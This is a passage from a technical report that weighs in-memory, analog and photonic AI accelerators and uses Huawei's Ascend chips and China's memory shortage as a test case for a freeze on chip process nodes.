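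Most of the possible gain therefore comes from larger systems at a somewhat higher cost per chip, and that gain is limited. If communication takes 47% of a job's time, removing it would let the same chips run the job 1.9 times as fast. After that, only more arithmetic capacity would help.

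## Computing inside memory and with analog signals

AI chips spend much of their time and energy moving weights from memory to the circuits that multiply them. Some designers want to do the arithmetic where the weights are stored, or to compute with analog currents or light instead of bits. Old process nodes suit both ideas, since most prototypes use logic between 12 and 40 nm. Their developers often cite gains of a hundredfold or more, but those figures usually describe either the energy used by a single array or a machine that has not been built yet.

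People use "in-memory computing" for three different techniques, and often advertise computing with light in the same terms.

| Technique | What does the multiplication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processing near memory | digital circuits beside the banks of a DRAM chip | exact |
| Digital in-memory computing | logic gates among the SRAM cells of a processor | exact |
| Analog in-memory computing | the memory cells themselves, by the current they let through | approximate |
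| Photonic computing | devices that dim a beam of light by a chosen amount | approximate |

### Processors beside memory banks

A DRAM chip divides its cells into banks, often 16 or 32. All the banks could deliver data at once, but the chip's pins can carry only a fraction of it. A small processor beside each bank can use the bandwidth that the pins cannot carry. Decode suits such processors because it needs only about two operations for each byte it reads.

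Samsung described an HBM stack of this kind in 2021. It uses a 20 nm memory process and does 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second. SK Hynix followed in 2022 with a graphics memory chip that does 1 trillion. Nvidia's B200 does more than 2,000 trillion, so these parts offer little for training or prefill. The processors also take up room, so Samsung's stack holds 6 gigabytes instead of 8.

The loss of capacity comes from the manufacturing process. *Sangam* (Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that logic transistors take up ten times as much area in a DRAM process as in a logic process and run more slowly. Earlier designs lost 25% to 75% of their memory density. The Sangam design avoids this loss by keeping the memory banks on DRAM chiplets and putting the arithmetic on a separate logic chiplet, joined to them by an interposer.

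Kiyawat and colleagues have only simulated Sangam, but in their simulations it produced tokens 6.4 to 10.3 times as fast as an H100 during decode and finished whole requests 2.8 to 4.2 times as fast. The H100 was still better at long prompts with short answers. Sangam's gain comes from memory bandwidth, which a freeze on logic nodes would not restrict.

### Digital arithmetic inside SRAM

Chips like IBM's NorthPole keep SRAM next to each core. Digital in-memory computing goes further and places the arithmetic among the memory cells. It can be very efficient on an old node. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists a 16 nm test chip from 2026 that does 63 operations per picojoule at 8-bit precision. A B200 does about 4.5 per picojoule at its peak.

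However, the B200's figure covers the whole package, while the test chip's figure leaves out the energy to load new weights, and the chip holds only about 130,000 of them. Reading a byte from the B200's HBM takes about 31 picojoules, nearly 1,000 times as much as one multiply-add on the test chip. Each weight would therefore have to serve about 1,000 tokens before the arithmetic used as much energy as the loading. Decode for a few users can't reuse weights that often, although training and prefill can.

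A chip could also hold the whole model in SRAM. *Ouroboros* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wafer-scale design with 54 gigabytes of SRAM that does everything in that memory, including attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier ones in its KV cache. In simulations, the design had on average 4.1 times the throughput and 4.2 times the energy efficiency of existing systems. SRAM's low density limits its capacity, so the whole wafer holds less than a third as much as one B200 package.

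### A matrix product in an analog array

An analog array stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance multiplied by the voltage. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents from the cells in a column add up on their shared wire, so each column produces a sum of products.

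The table repeats the earlier systolic array example, with weights 1 and 2 in the top row, 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and inputs 5 and 6. One unit of weight is 10 microsiemens (µS), and one unit of input is 0.01 volts.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.05 V | 10 µS × 0.05 V = 0.5 µA | 20 µS × 0.05 V = 1.0 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.06 V | 30 µS × 0.06 V = 1.8 µA | 40 µS × 0.06 V = 2.4 µA |
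| Current in the column | 2.3 µA | 3.4 µA |

At 0.1 microamperes per unit, the currents represent 23 and 34, the same results the systolic array produced in three steps. A larger analog array would still need only one step. To represent negative weights, designers use a pair of columns and subtract one current from the other.

The rest of the chip is digital, so a digital-to-analog converter has to set each voltage and an analog-to-digital converter has to measure each current. If the analog-to-digital converter can only distinguish levels 0.5 microamperes apart, it outputs 25 and 35.

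The cells also introduce errors. If the 40 µS cell ends up at 42 µS after programming, the second column gives 35.2 instead of 34. Random noise changes the currents slightly at every reading. In phase-change memory, which stores data in a material that switches between glassy and crystalline states, conductance also drifts downwards over time. Digital logic can scale the results to correct drift that affects all cells equally, but scaling can't correct differences in drift between cells.

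### Converters, noise and array size

Higher precision quickly becomes expensive. A converter typically samples a voltage on a capacitor, and the random motion of electrons disturbs that voltage. The size of this thermal noise and the energy needed to charge the capacitor are roughly

noise voltage² = kT ÷ C and energy = C × V²,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, C is the capacitance and V is the voltage range. One more bit halves the gap between neighbouring levels, so the noise voltage has to halve as well. That takes four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy.

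With a range of 1 volt, this sets a minimum of about 0.003 picojoules for an 8-bit reading and 0.8 picojoules for a 12-bit one. Real 8-bit converters use much more, mostly in their comparators and logic, and at low precision each added bit comes closer to doubling their energy use than quadrupling it. The fourfold rule therefore explains why analog chips avoid high precision better than it explains how much energy they use today.

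Large arrays spread the cost of conversion. An array with n rows and n columns does n² multiply-adds but needs only n conversions on each side:

energy per multiply-add = cell energy + (input conversion + output conversion) ÷ n.

If converting one input to analog and one output back to digital takes 2 picojoules in total, and a cell takes 0.01 picojoules per multiply-add, then each multiply-add, including its share of the conversions, uses 1.01 picojoules in a 2-by-2 array and 0.014 picojoules in a 512-by-512 array.

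Arrays can't grow indefinitely, however. With four times as many rows, the sum of random products is typically twice as large, so the converter needs one more bit to measure it in equally fine steps. If thermal noise sets the limit, that extra bit quadruples the energy per conversion, which cancels the saving from the larger array. Designers can accept coarser steps instead, since neural networks tolerate some rounding.

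Voltage also drops along the wires of a large array, so distant cells receive less than they should. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) found that training a network with simple random noise prepares it well for converter rounding and noisy cells, but less well for this voltage drop.

### What IBM and others have measured

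Writing to an analog array is slow. In Narayanan and colleagues' chip, the controller erases a block of cells and then programs them one at a time. Such chips therefore have to keep every weight in the array, which makes capacity as important as speed.

| Chip | Logic process | Memory | Weights on the chip | Weights per mm² | Operations per picojoule, array only | Task | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
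| Flash chip, 2022 | 40 nm | flash | 76 million | 410,000 | 5.2 | detecting body poses | – |
| IBM speech chip, 2023 | 14 nm | phase-change | 8.5 million | 66,000 | 20 | transcribing speech | 0.9 |
| IBM 64-core chip, 2023 | 14 nm | phase-change | 4 million | 28,000 | 9.8 | images, 10 classes | 0.9 |
| Resistive chip, 2025 | 65 nm | resistive | 64,000 | 3,900 | 20.7 | handwritten digits | 1.6 |
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | 14 nm | 3D flash | 24 million | 4.8 million | 4.2 | images, 10 and 100 classes | 0.4 and 3.2 |

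The IBM speech chip shows how much efficiency is lost between an array and a system. Its arrays do 20 operations per picojoule. According to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, the best whole chip reached 12.4 operations per picojoule on the speech task, which needed five chips for 45 million weights. Ambrogio and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* that the chip still lacks the digital cores and SRAM that a complete product would need.

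The chip from IBM and Micron is the most important result of 2026 for large models because it stores weights so densely. It consists of a 14 nm logic die bonded to a wafer of 3D flash, which stacks memory cells in many tiers. It holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 14,000 square millimetres, or 17 dies at the reticle limit. At the density of IBM's speech chip, the same model would fill nearly 15 wafers. Taalas's HC1 stores about twice as many weights per square millimetre, but it uses a 6 nm process and its weights can't be changed.

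Most of the new chip's area is logic. The flash covers only about 0.25 square millimetres of the chip's 5, and Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the rest by removing test features. Each array uses only one tier at a time, so extra tiers would add capacity but not speed. The cells store 16 levels, but the errors are about as large as those of digital arithmetic with 3-bit weights. The test network had only 11 million weights, and software handled everything except the matrix products.

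### Language models on noisy arrays

Nobody has run a large language model entirely on chips like these, so the evidence about accuracy comes mainly from simulations. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) applied a noise model from IBM's 64-core chip to Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with 3.8 billion weights. The language model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.0% to 62.0%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 79.9% to 58.5%.

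They then trained the model to tolerate errors. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and the new version learned to imitate its predictions while the software added random noise to the weights and clipped the largest ones. This raised the average score under noise to 66.2% and the mathematics score to 71.4%. Training took about 230 hours on 96 older Nvidia chips. An ordinary 4-bit digital version of Phi-3-mini averaged 67.6%, still slightly better than the trained analog model.

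Karfakis and Gupta (2026) avoid retraining in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. In their simulation of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0% with 6-bit converters and resistive cells one day after programming. One cause is that all the columns of an array share a converter range, so a few large outputs make the steps too coarse for the others.

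The method subtracts the average input in advance and adds its contribution back digitally. It also mixes the rows and columns of each weight matrix so that no single value stands out, then undoes the mixing with digital circuits. Accuracy recovered to 72.2% with the same arrays and converters.

Changing the type of model could also help with noise. Ordinary language models generate one token at a time and don't revise earlier ones, so an early error affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models revise a whole passage several times. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in the weights as ordinary models. Their evidence includes measurements on a cluster of sixteen 28 nm flash chips.

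### Peking University's equation solver

An analog computer can reach high precision by repeating a crude calculation to correct the remaining error. Suppose a machine has to solve 4x = 10 but multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.25. It first gets x = 2. An exact multiplication shows that 4 × 2 falls short of 10 by 2, so the machine multiplies this shortfall by 0.2 and adds the result, 0.4, to x. The next correction is 0.08, which brings x to 2.48, and further rounds bring it closer to 2.5.

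In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University solved matrix equations by repeatedly correcting an approximate analog solution. A small array of 40 nm resistive cells gives the approximate solution in one step, and a larger chip computes the remaining error. The cells hold only 3 bits each, so the larger chip splits every number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces separately and adds up the results. Each round adds about 3 bits of precision, and the system solved 16-by-16 matrix equations to 24 bits in about ten rounds.

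Splitting the calculation into pieces multiplies the work, and three rounds on a 4-by-4 matrix with 12-bit numbers took 288 low-precision matrix products. Zuo and colleagues write that the approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput of digital processors at the same precision, but the South China Morning Post reported that this depends on future improvements. The array that finds the approximate solutions is only 8 by 8 and sits on a circuit board with separate amplifiers. Mannocci, Pedretti and colleagues have since put a similar solver on one chip, using SRAM (*A fully integrated analogue closed-loop in-memory computing accelerator*, 2026).

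The main demonstration was for wireless communication, where base stations have to solve such equations. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices and rarely solve equations, although some training methods do both. The 1,000-fold figure therefore doesn't apply to AI chips in general.

### Arithmetic with light

A photonic processor represents an input as the brightness of a beam and a weight as the share of light a modulator lets through. A beam at 60% brightness that passes through a modulator set to 50% comes out at 30%. Detectors turn the light into currents, which add up as they do in an electrical array.

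The photonic processor Lightmatter presented in 2025 is the most capable so far. It has four 128-by-128 photonic cores and 12 nm control chips. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, report that it performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. It ran BERT and several image networks, and on one image test it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic without retraining.

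That is about 0.8 operations per picojoule. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip from 2017, performs about 0.4 at 16-bit precision, so the photonic processor is roughly twice as efficient at the same node. But the V100 is nearly twice as fast and has 21 billion transistors. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the photonic processor has 50 billion transistors and a million optical components, which circuits have to keep stable as the temperature changes. Its four photonic cores also cover about 1,400 square millimetres, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025).

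Lightelligence designed PACE for low latency. Its 64-by-64 array, controlled by a 28 nm chip, completes a matrix product in 3 nanoseconds. Dumé reports that PACE solved one type of optimisation problem 500 times as fast as the best graphics processors. But its inputs are single bits, and 64 × 64 multiply-adds every 3 nanoseconds come to only 2.7 trillion operations per second. Liu and Hua, who work for Lightelligence, say the remaining obstacles include optical loss, noise, yield and packaging.

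*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that avoids most conversions between analog and digital signals. Light multiplies the numbers, and analog electronics do the remaining steps. The signal goes around this loop about every 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts the result to digital form only after the signal settles. The loop also pulls the signal back towards the right answer when noise disturbs it.

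The hardware has 16 light sources and 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks one after another. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, but the first layer, with 12,544 weights, was digital. The advertised efficiency of 500 operations per picojoule is a projection for a much larger machine. The design needs models that repeat the same layer until the result stops changing, which today's leading language models don't do.

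### How much of the gain would survive in a full system

The hoped-for tenfold gain would come from decode. A B200 uses about 15 picojoules to fetch a 4-bit weight from HBM, while the flash array from IBM and Micron uses about 0.5 picojoules for the whole multiply-add. For one user, the array saves energy thirtyfold, even though it is built on a much older node. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100 for models that fit on the chip. Büchel and colleagues cite a simulated gain of up to a thousandfold over graphics processors for mixtures of experts.

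Batching removes most of this advantage. If 100 users share each fetch, the B200 uses about 0.15 picojoules per multiply-add for fetching and, at its peak, 0.2 for arithmetic, which together is less than the flash array uses. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from batching. If a model serves 120 users and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes fewer than four tokens at a time on average, so analog arrays would keep more of their advantage.

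Attention imposes a second limit, because flash wears out too soon to hold the KV cache. Resistive cells have the same problem, and both kinds of memory also write too slowly, according to *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025). Most analog designs therefore leave attention to digital circuits and ordinary memory. The table uses the earlier example of a B200 serving a model with 70 gigabytes of weights and a 1-gigabyte cache per user. It assumes that analog arrays take over all the weights and need no time.

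| Users in the batch | Read from HBM per step now | Read with weights in analog arrays | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 1 GB | 71× |
| 10 | 80 GB | 10 GB | 8× |
| 50 | 120 GB | 50 GB | 2.4× |
| 120 | 190 GB | 120 GB | 1.6× |

Analog circuits might eventually handle attention as well. Leroux and colleagues simulated arrays of small capacitors, which are quick to rewrite, and estimated up to 100 times less delay and 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor for attention alone. Their adapted model performed about as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But each cell covers about 1 square micrometre, so a cache of a billion numbers would take 1,000 square millimetres of silicon for every user. Silicon cells also lose their charge within milliseconds, though cells made with newer materials could be smaller and hold it for seconds.

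Energy use is also the wrong measure of performance per dollar, since electricity is only about 9% of the lifetime cost of a chip bought at Nvidia's prices. The flash chip's silicon doesn't save money either. At the prices Graening and colleagues give for 12 nm and 5 nm silicon, a trillion peak operations per second costs about 10 cents in the flash chip's logic and 9 cents in the B200's, and the flash chip's figure excludes the flash wafer and the bonding.

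Analog arrays would therefore make AI cheaper mainly by continuing to compute when a graphics processor would be waiting for memory. A tenfold gain in speed or energy efficiency looks possible for small batches, but a gain of less than twofold is more likely for large batches unless the arrays also compute attention.

### Training and products on sale

Training would gain much less, because its constant weight updates wear out the cells and take far too long when the chip has to program cells one by one. Büchel and colleagues call analog in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training", and IBM and Microsoft both trained their networks on digital hardware before transferring the weights. Some laboratories are developing cells that change in small, even steps, but Eun, Lee and colleagues note in *ECRAM Switching-Curve-Aware Analog Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models* (2026) that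 researchers have often evaluated such cells on small networks. Weight updates are not a problem for digital in-memory computing, because SRAM is exact and quick to rewrite.

The few products on sale are for inference or special tasks. The American company d-Matrix announced a card based on digital in-memory computing in 2024. Mythic designed the 40 nm flash chip in the table for cameras and other small devices. The German company Q.ANT offers a photonic processor in a server that fits a standard rack. *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026) repeats Q.ANT's claim of 50 times the performance of graphics processors at a thirtieth of the energy, without naming the processors or tasks compared. Lightmatter has a working photonic processor but now concentrates on optical links between chips. It points out that moving data would still limit a computer whose arithmetic used almost no energy.

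## China's AI chips as a test of a fixed node

China's chipmakers already work under something close to a node freeze. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so SMIC has to print fine patterns with older ones. This often means exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies N+3, SMIC's best process, as an improved version of the company's 7 nm technology that still falls short of 5 nm. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 packs transistors 38% less densely than Intel's 18A process, although N+3's finest wires are closer together.

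Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, therefore gives some idea of what a strong company can do without finer nodes.

### Huawei's plan for 2026 to 2028

Huawei announced its plan for the Ascend line in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. The Ascend 950 came in 2026, the 960 should follow in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Huawei wants each generation to double the performance of the one before. The 950 and 960 use N+3, and the 970 will probably use SMIC's next process, which should be only about 20% denser. The planned gain from the 950 to the 970 therefore splits into

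4 ≈ 1.2 (density) × 3.3 (everything else).

Epoch AI expects most of the remaining factor to come from larger dies or more dies per package. If all of it did, the 950's 800 square millimetres of logic would grow to about 2,700, or between six and seven dies of the present size. Huawei also plans to raise memory bandwidth 3.6-fold, from 4 to 14.4 terabytes per second.

If the package's production cost grew in proportion to its logic area, peak performance per dollar of that cost would rise by only 20% in almost three years, or about 7% a year. Better yields could add to this. Reducing defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre would raise the share of the 950's dies that work from 45% to 67% and cut the cost of each working die by a third. Larger dies would lower yields. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 20% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

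Huawei's most recent generation change, from the 910C to the 950, shows little gain from better circuits. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about 0.5 H100s, and its production totals imply a rating of about 0.8 for the 910C. The 950 has 40% less logic silicon, so by this measure its speed per square millimetre is only about 6% higher. Part of the 950's die is used for features that make the chip easier to program.

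The larger gain came from number formats. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. A customer who can switch from 16-bit numbers on the 910C to 4-bit numbers on the 950 gets about four times as many operations per square millimetre.

### The gap to Nvidia's B300

Nvidia's B300 has a peak 4-bit speed of 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, 6.75 times the 950's 2 quadrillion. That gap breaks down roughly as follows:

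6.75 ≈ 2 (silicon area) × 1.5 (Nvidia's emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic) × 2.25 (density, clock speed, power and design).

Density can explain only part of the last factor. Even the 3 nm process of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips is only about twice as dense as N+3, and the B300's process is older and less dense. SMIC's process indirectly accounts for part of the difference in area, because Huawei probably chose small dies to protect its yield.

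The gap per dollar depends heavily on the price of the 950DT, the version with HBM. Epoch AI had no authoritative figure and assumed $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much peak performance per dollar, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. But Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255).

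| Chip and purchase price | Peak 4-bit operations per second, per dollar | Nvidia's lead | Memory bandwidth per dollar | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, $40,000 | 338 billion | – | 0.20 GB/s | – |
| Ascend 950DT, $20,000 (assumed) | 100 billion | 3.4× | 0.20 GB/s | none |
| Ascend 950DT, $37,255 (quoted) | 54 billion | 6.3× | 0.11 GB/s | 1.9× |
| Ascend 950PR, about $11,900 | 168 billion | 2.0× | 0.13 GB/s | 1.5× |

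The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but cheaper, slower memory. Nvidia's peak performance per dollar is only twice that of the 950PR, even though the 950PR's price has risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Most of the 950DT's disadvantage at the quoted price therefore comes from something other than its transistors.

These comparisons use purchase prices, and Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make. Huawei's margin is unknown. If it is smaller than Nvidia's, comparing production costs would show a wider gap.

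On paper, Nvidia's per-chip lead over Huawei will grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Part of Nvidia's growing lead comes from finer nodes, which Nvidia couldn't move to either under a worldwide freeze.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer to the density limit is LogicFolding, which splits circuits between stacked dies so that signals travel shorter distances. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, argues in *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* (2026) that chipmakers should measure progress by the time signals take, not by the size of transistors.

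Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. To calculate density, it counts the transistors in every layer but divides by the footprint of a single layer. Wu Zihao, a consultant quoted in Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), objects that Huawei's formula also inflates density by 35.7% compared with the industry's usual one. The last column below applies that correction to the whole plan for Huawei's phone chips.

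| Year | Transistors per mm² of footprint, Huawei's formula | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (no stacking) | 155 million | 114 million |
| 2026 | 238 million | 175 million |
| 2030 | 292 million | 215 million |
| 2031 | 400 million | 295 million |

The corrected figure for 2025 almost exactly matches the 113 million that Epoch AI gives for N+3, so Wu seems to be right about the level. His correction does not change the 54% increase in 2026, because it applies equally to both years. By Huawei's own count, two full layers of its 2025 logic would reach only 310 million, so meeting the 2031 target would require a third layer, denser circuits or both.

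The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone chip that Huawei launched in September 2026. Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) lists claimed power cuts of 41% for the main processor cores, 58% for the graphics processor and 66% for the neural-network processor. Huawei made these comparisons at equal performance, so some of the saving may come from running more transistors at a lower voltage, not just from shorter wires.

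The density figure leaves out how much silicon the chip uses. Based on photographs of the chip, IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that it has two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, while an earlier Kirin had a single die of 122. Huawei used twice the silicon to get about 1.5 times the transistors, so density per square millimetre of silicon fell by nearly a quarter.

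One reason is that the two dies differ. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi describes a computing die apparently made on N+3 and a lower die that holds cache and communication circuits and was apparently made on the older N+2. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area. In *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, Downing (2026) questions how much logic the chip stacks. Each major block does span both dies, with arithmetic above and the memory it uses directly below, so the chip does more than place a separate cache under a processor.

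LogicFolding has therefore reduced power and footprint, but there is no sign yet that it makes transistors cheaper.

Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, because AI dies are much larger and hotter than phone dies and so harder to stack. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, which gives its engineers many chips on which to find and fix problems. According to Caixin, the new Kirin's yield is already slightly better than its predecessor's, but Huawei still lacks mature software for designing stacked circuits. Of the about 50 million connections between the layers, 5 to 10 million carry signals and the rest help distribute power.

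### Wei Shaojun's 14 nm proposal

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, says that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips. His figures are 120 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS) and 2 TFLOPS per watt, which imply a power draw of 60 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design strictly hypothetical and notes that there is no evidence that China could build it with its current technology.

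The comparison depends on the number format, which Wei did not specify. If he meant 4-bit numbers, the B200 is about four times as efficient as his design, at 8.3 TFLOPS per watt, and the B300 is more than five times as efficient. If he meant 16-bit numbers, his design compares much better.

| Chip | Process | 16-bit speed | Power | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's design, if 16-bit | 14 nm | 120 TFLOPS | 60 W | 2.0 |
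| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 125 TFLOPS | 300 W | 0.4 |
| Galileo G7 (simulated) | 12 nm | 324 TFLOPS | 200 W | 1.6 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 TFLOPS | 250 W | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 5 nm class | about 2,250 TFLOPS | 1,200 W | 1.9 |

Wei reportedly also said the design beats the A100. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* points out that the A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS, so the claim is false for speed but could be true for efficiency. Two TFLOPS per watt would be about five times the efficiency of the V100, a real chip from a similar node. Only the simulated Galileo comes close at 12 nm.

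Matching one B200 at 16-bit precision would take about 19 of Wei's chips. If those chips needed as much silicon per operation as the V100, then at the silicon prices Graening and colleagues give, their logic would cost roughly $800 at 12 nm, compared with $400 for the B200's at 5 nm. These estimates leave out defects, memory, bonding and the network between the chips.

The proposal makes most sense for decode. Tom's Hardware suggests that Wei may have in mind about 2.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per chip. Nineteen chips would then have about 47 terabytes per second, six times a B200's bandwidth. The design could plausibly rival Nvidia's chips on memory-bound work, but Wei's figures do not support the same claim for training.

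### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Memory limits China's AI chip production in 2026 more than the process node does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, using memory from four sources.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | ordinary low-power DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
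| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Half of them have no HBM at all.

Logic takes far fewer wafers than HBM. If 45% of dies work, a year's supply of logic dies for both versions of the 950 needs about 33,000 wafers. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, will start about that many wafers for HBM every month by the end of 2026.

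To separate the effects of memory and chip performance, Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte.

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each unit of it, so it makes about 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028 those factors should be 11 and 9, which would narrow the gap to about 100-fold. If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia today and SMIC could supply the extra logic, Nvidia would make only 2.7 times as much computing power. Weaker chips should be almost as large a handicap as scarce memory by 2028, when Nvidia will have moved to finer nodes and may pair less memory with each chip.

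Recent news suggests that Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and the chips performed more like the previous generation in tests. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) adds that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei ships its own brand of HBM without naming the source.

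The shortage explains much of the 950DT's price. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E in China at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Four stacks at that price would cost about $16,000, more than twice the production cost of an entire B200. According to the same report, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip.

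Huawei also tries to waste less of its logic and memory. Shan and Patel (2026) found in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the company sorts both logic dies and memory by quality and pairs weak memory with weak logic in cheaper versions of the chip. Nvidia sorts only the logic by quality.

### Ascend chips in use

Despite these limits, Ascend chips now do commercial work on a large scale. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that during two hours of ordinary service, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the first token of the answer typically arrived after 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. The wait was short partly because DeepSeek reused saved results from earlier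 requests for most of the input tokens. The chips were 950DTs, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026).

DeepSeek puts its revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. At that rate, a 250,000-yuan chip would generate revenue equal to its purchase price in about 88 days of continuous use. This doesn't subtract operating costs, and two hours may not represent a year. Still, the figure suggests that a chip with several times worse peak performance per dollar than Nvidia's can be well worth buying when computing power is scarce.

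Training has gone less well. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that an existing DeepSeek model was successfully refined on Huawei chips, but says Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

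Analysts disagree about how much of this is due to software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Software can matter as much as several chip generations. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another.

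### How a worldwide freeze would differ

Huawei's results are not a fair guide to a node freeze because the company has other handicaps, several of which make a freeze look more effective than it would be.

Memory is the most important of these. A freeze on logic nodes would leave SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron free to sell HBM to everyone, so chipmakers would not face the prices or shortage that China does. Chipmakers could also buy the tools that export controls keep SMIC from buying. A 7 nm wafer from TSMC should therefore cost less than one from SMIC, which has to use older lithography machines and extra exposures.

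Weak software skews the evidence from China in the same direction. Nvidia, Google and AMD would enter a freeze with software that already uses their chips well, and their customers would not have to move to an unfamiliar system. They would also share the work of finding improvements, whereas Huawei has to find many improvements on its own, with fewer suppliers.

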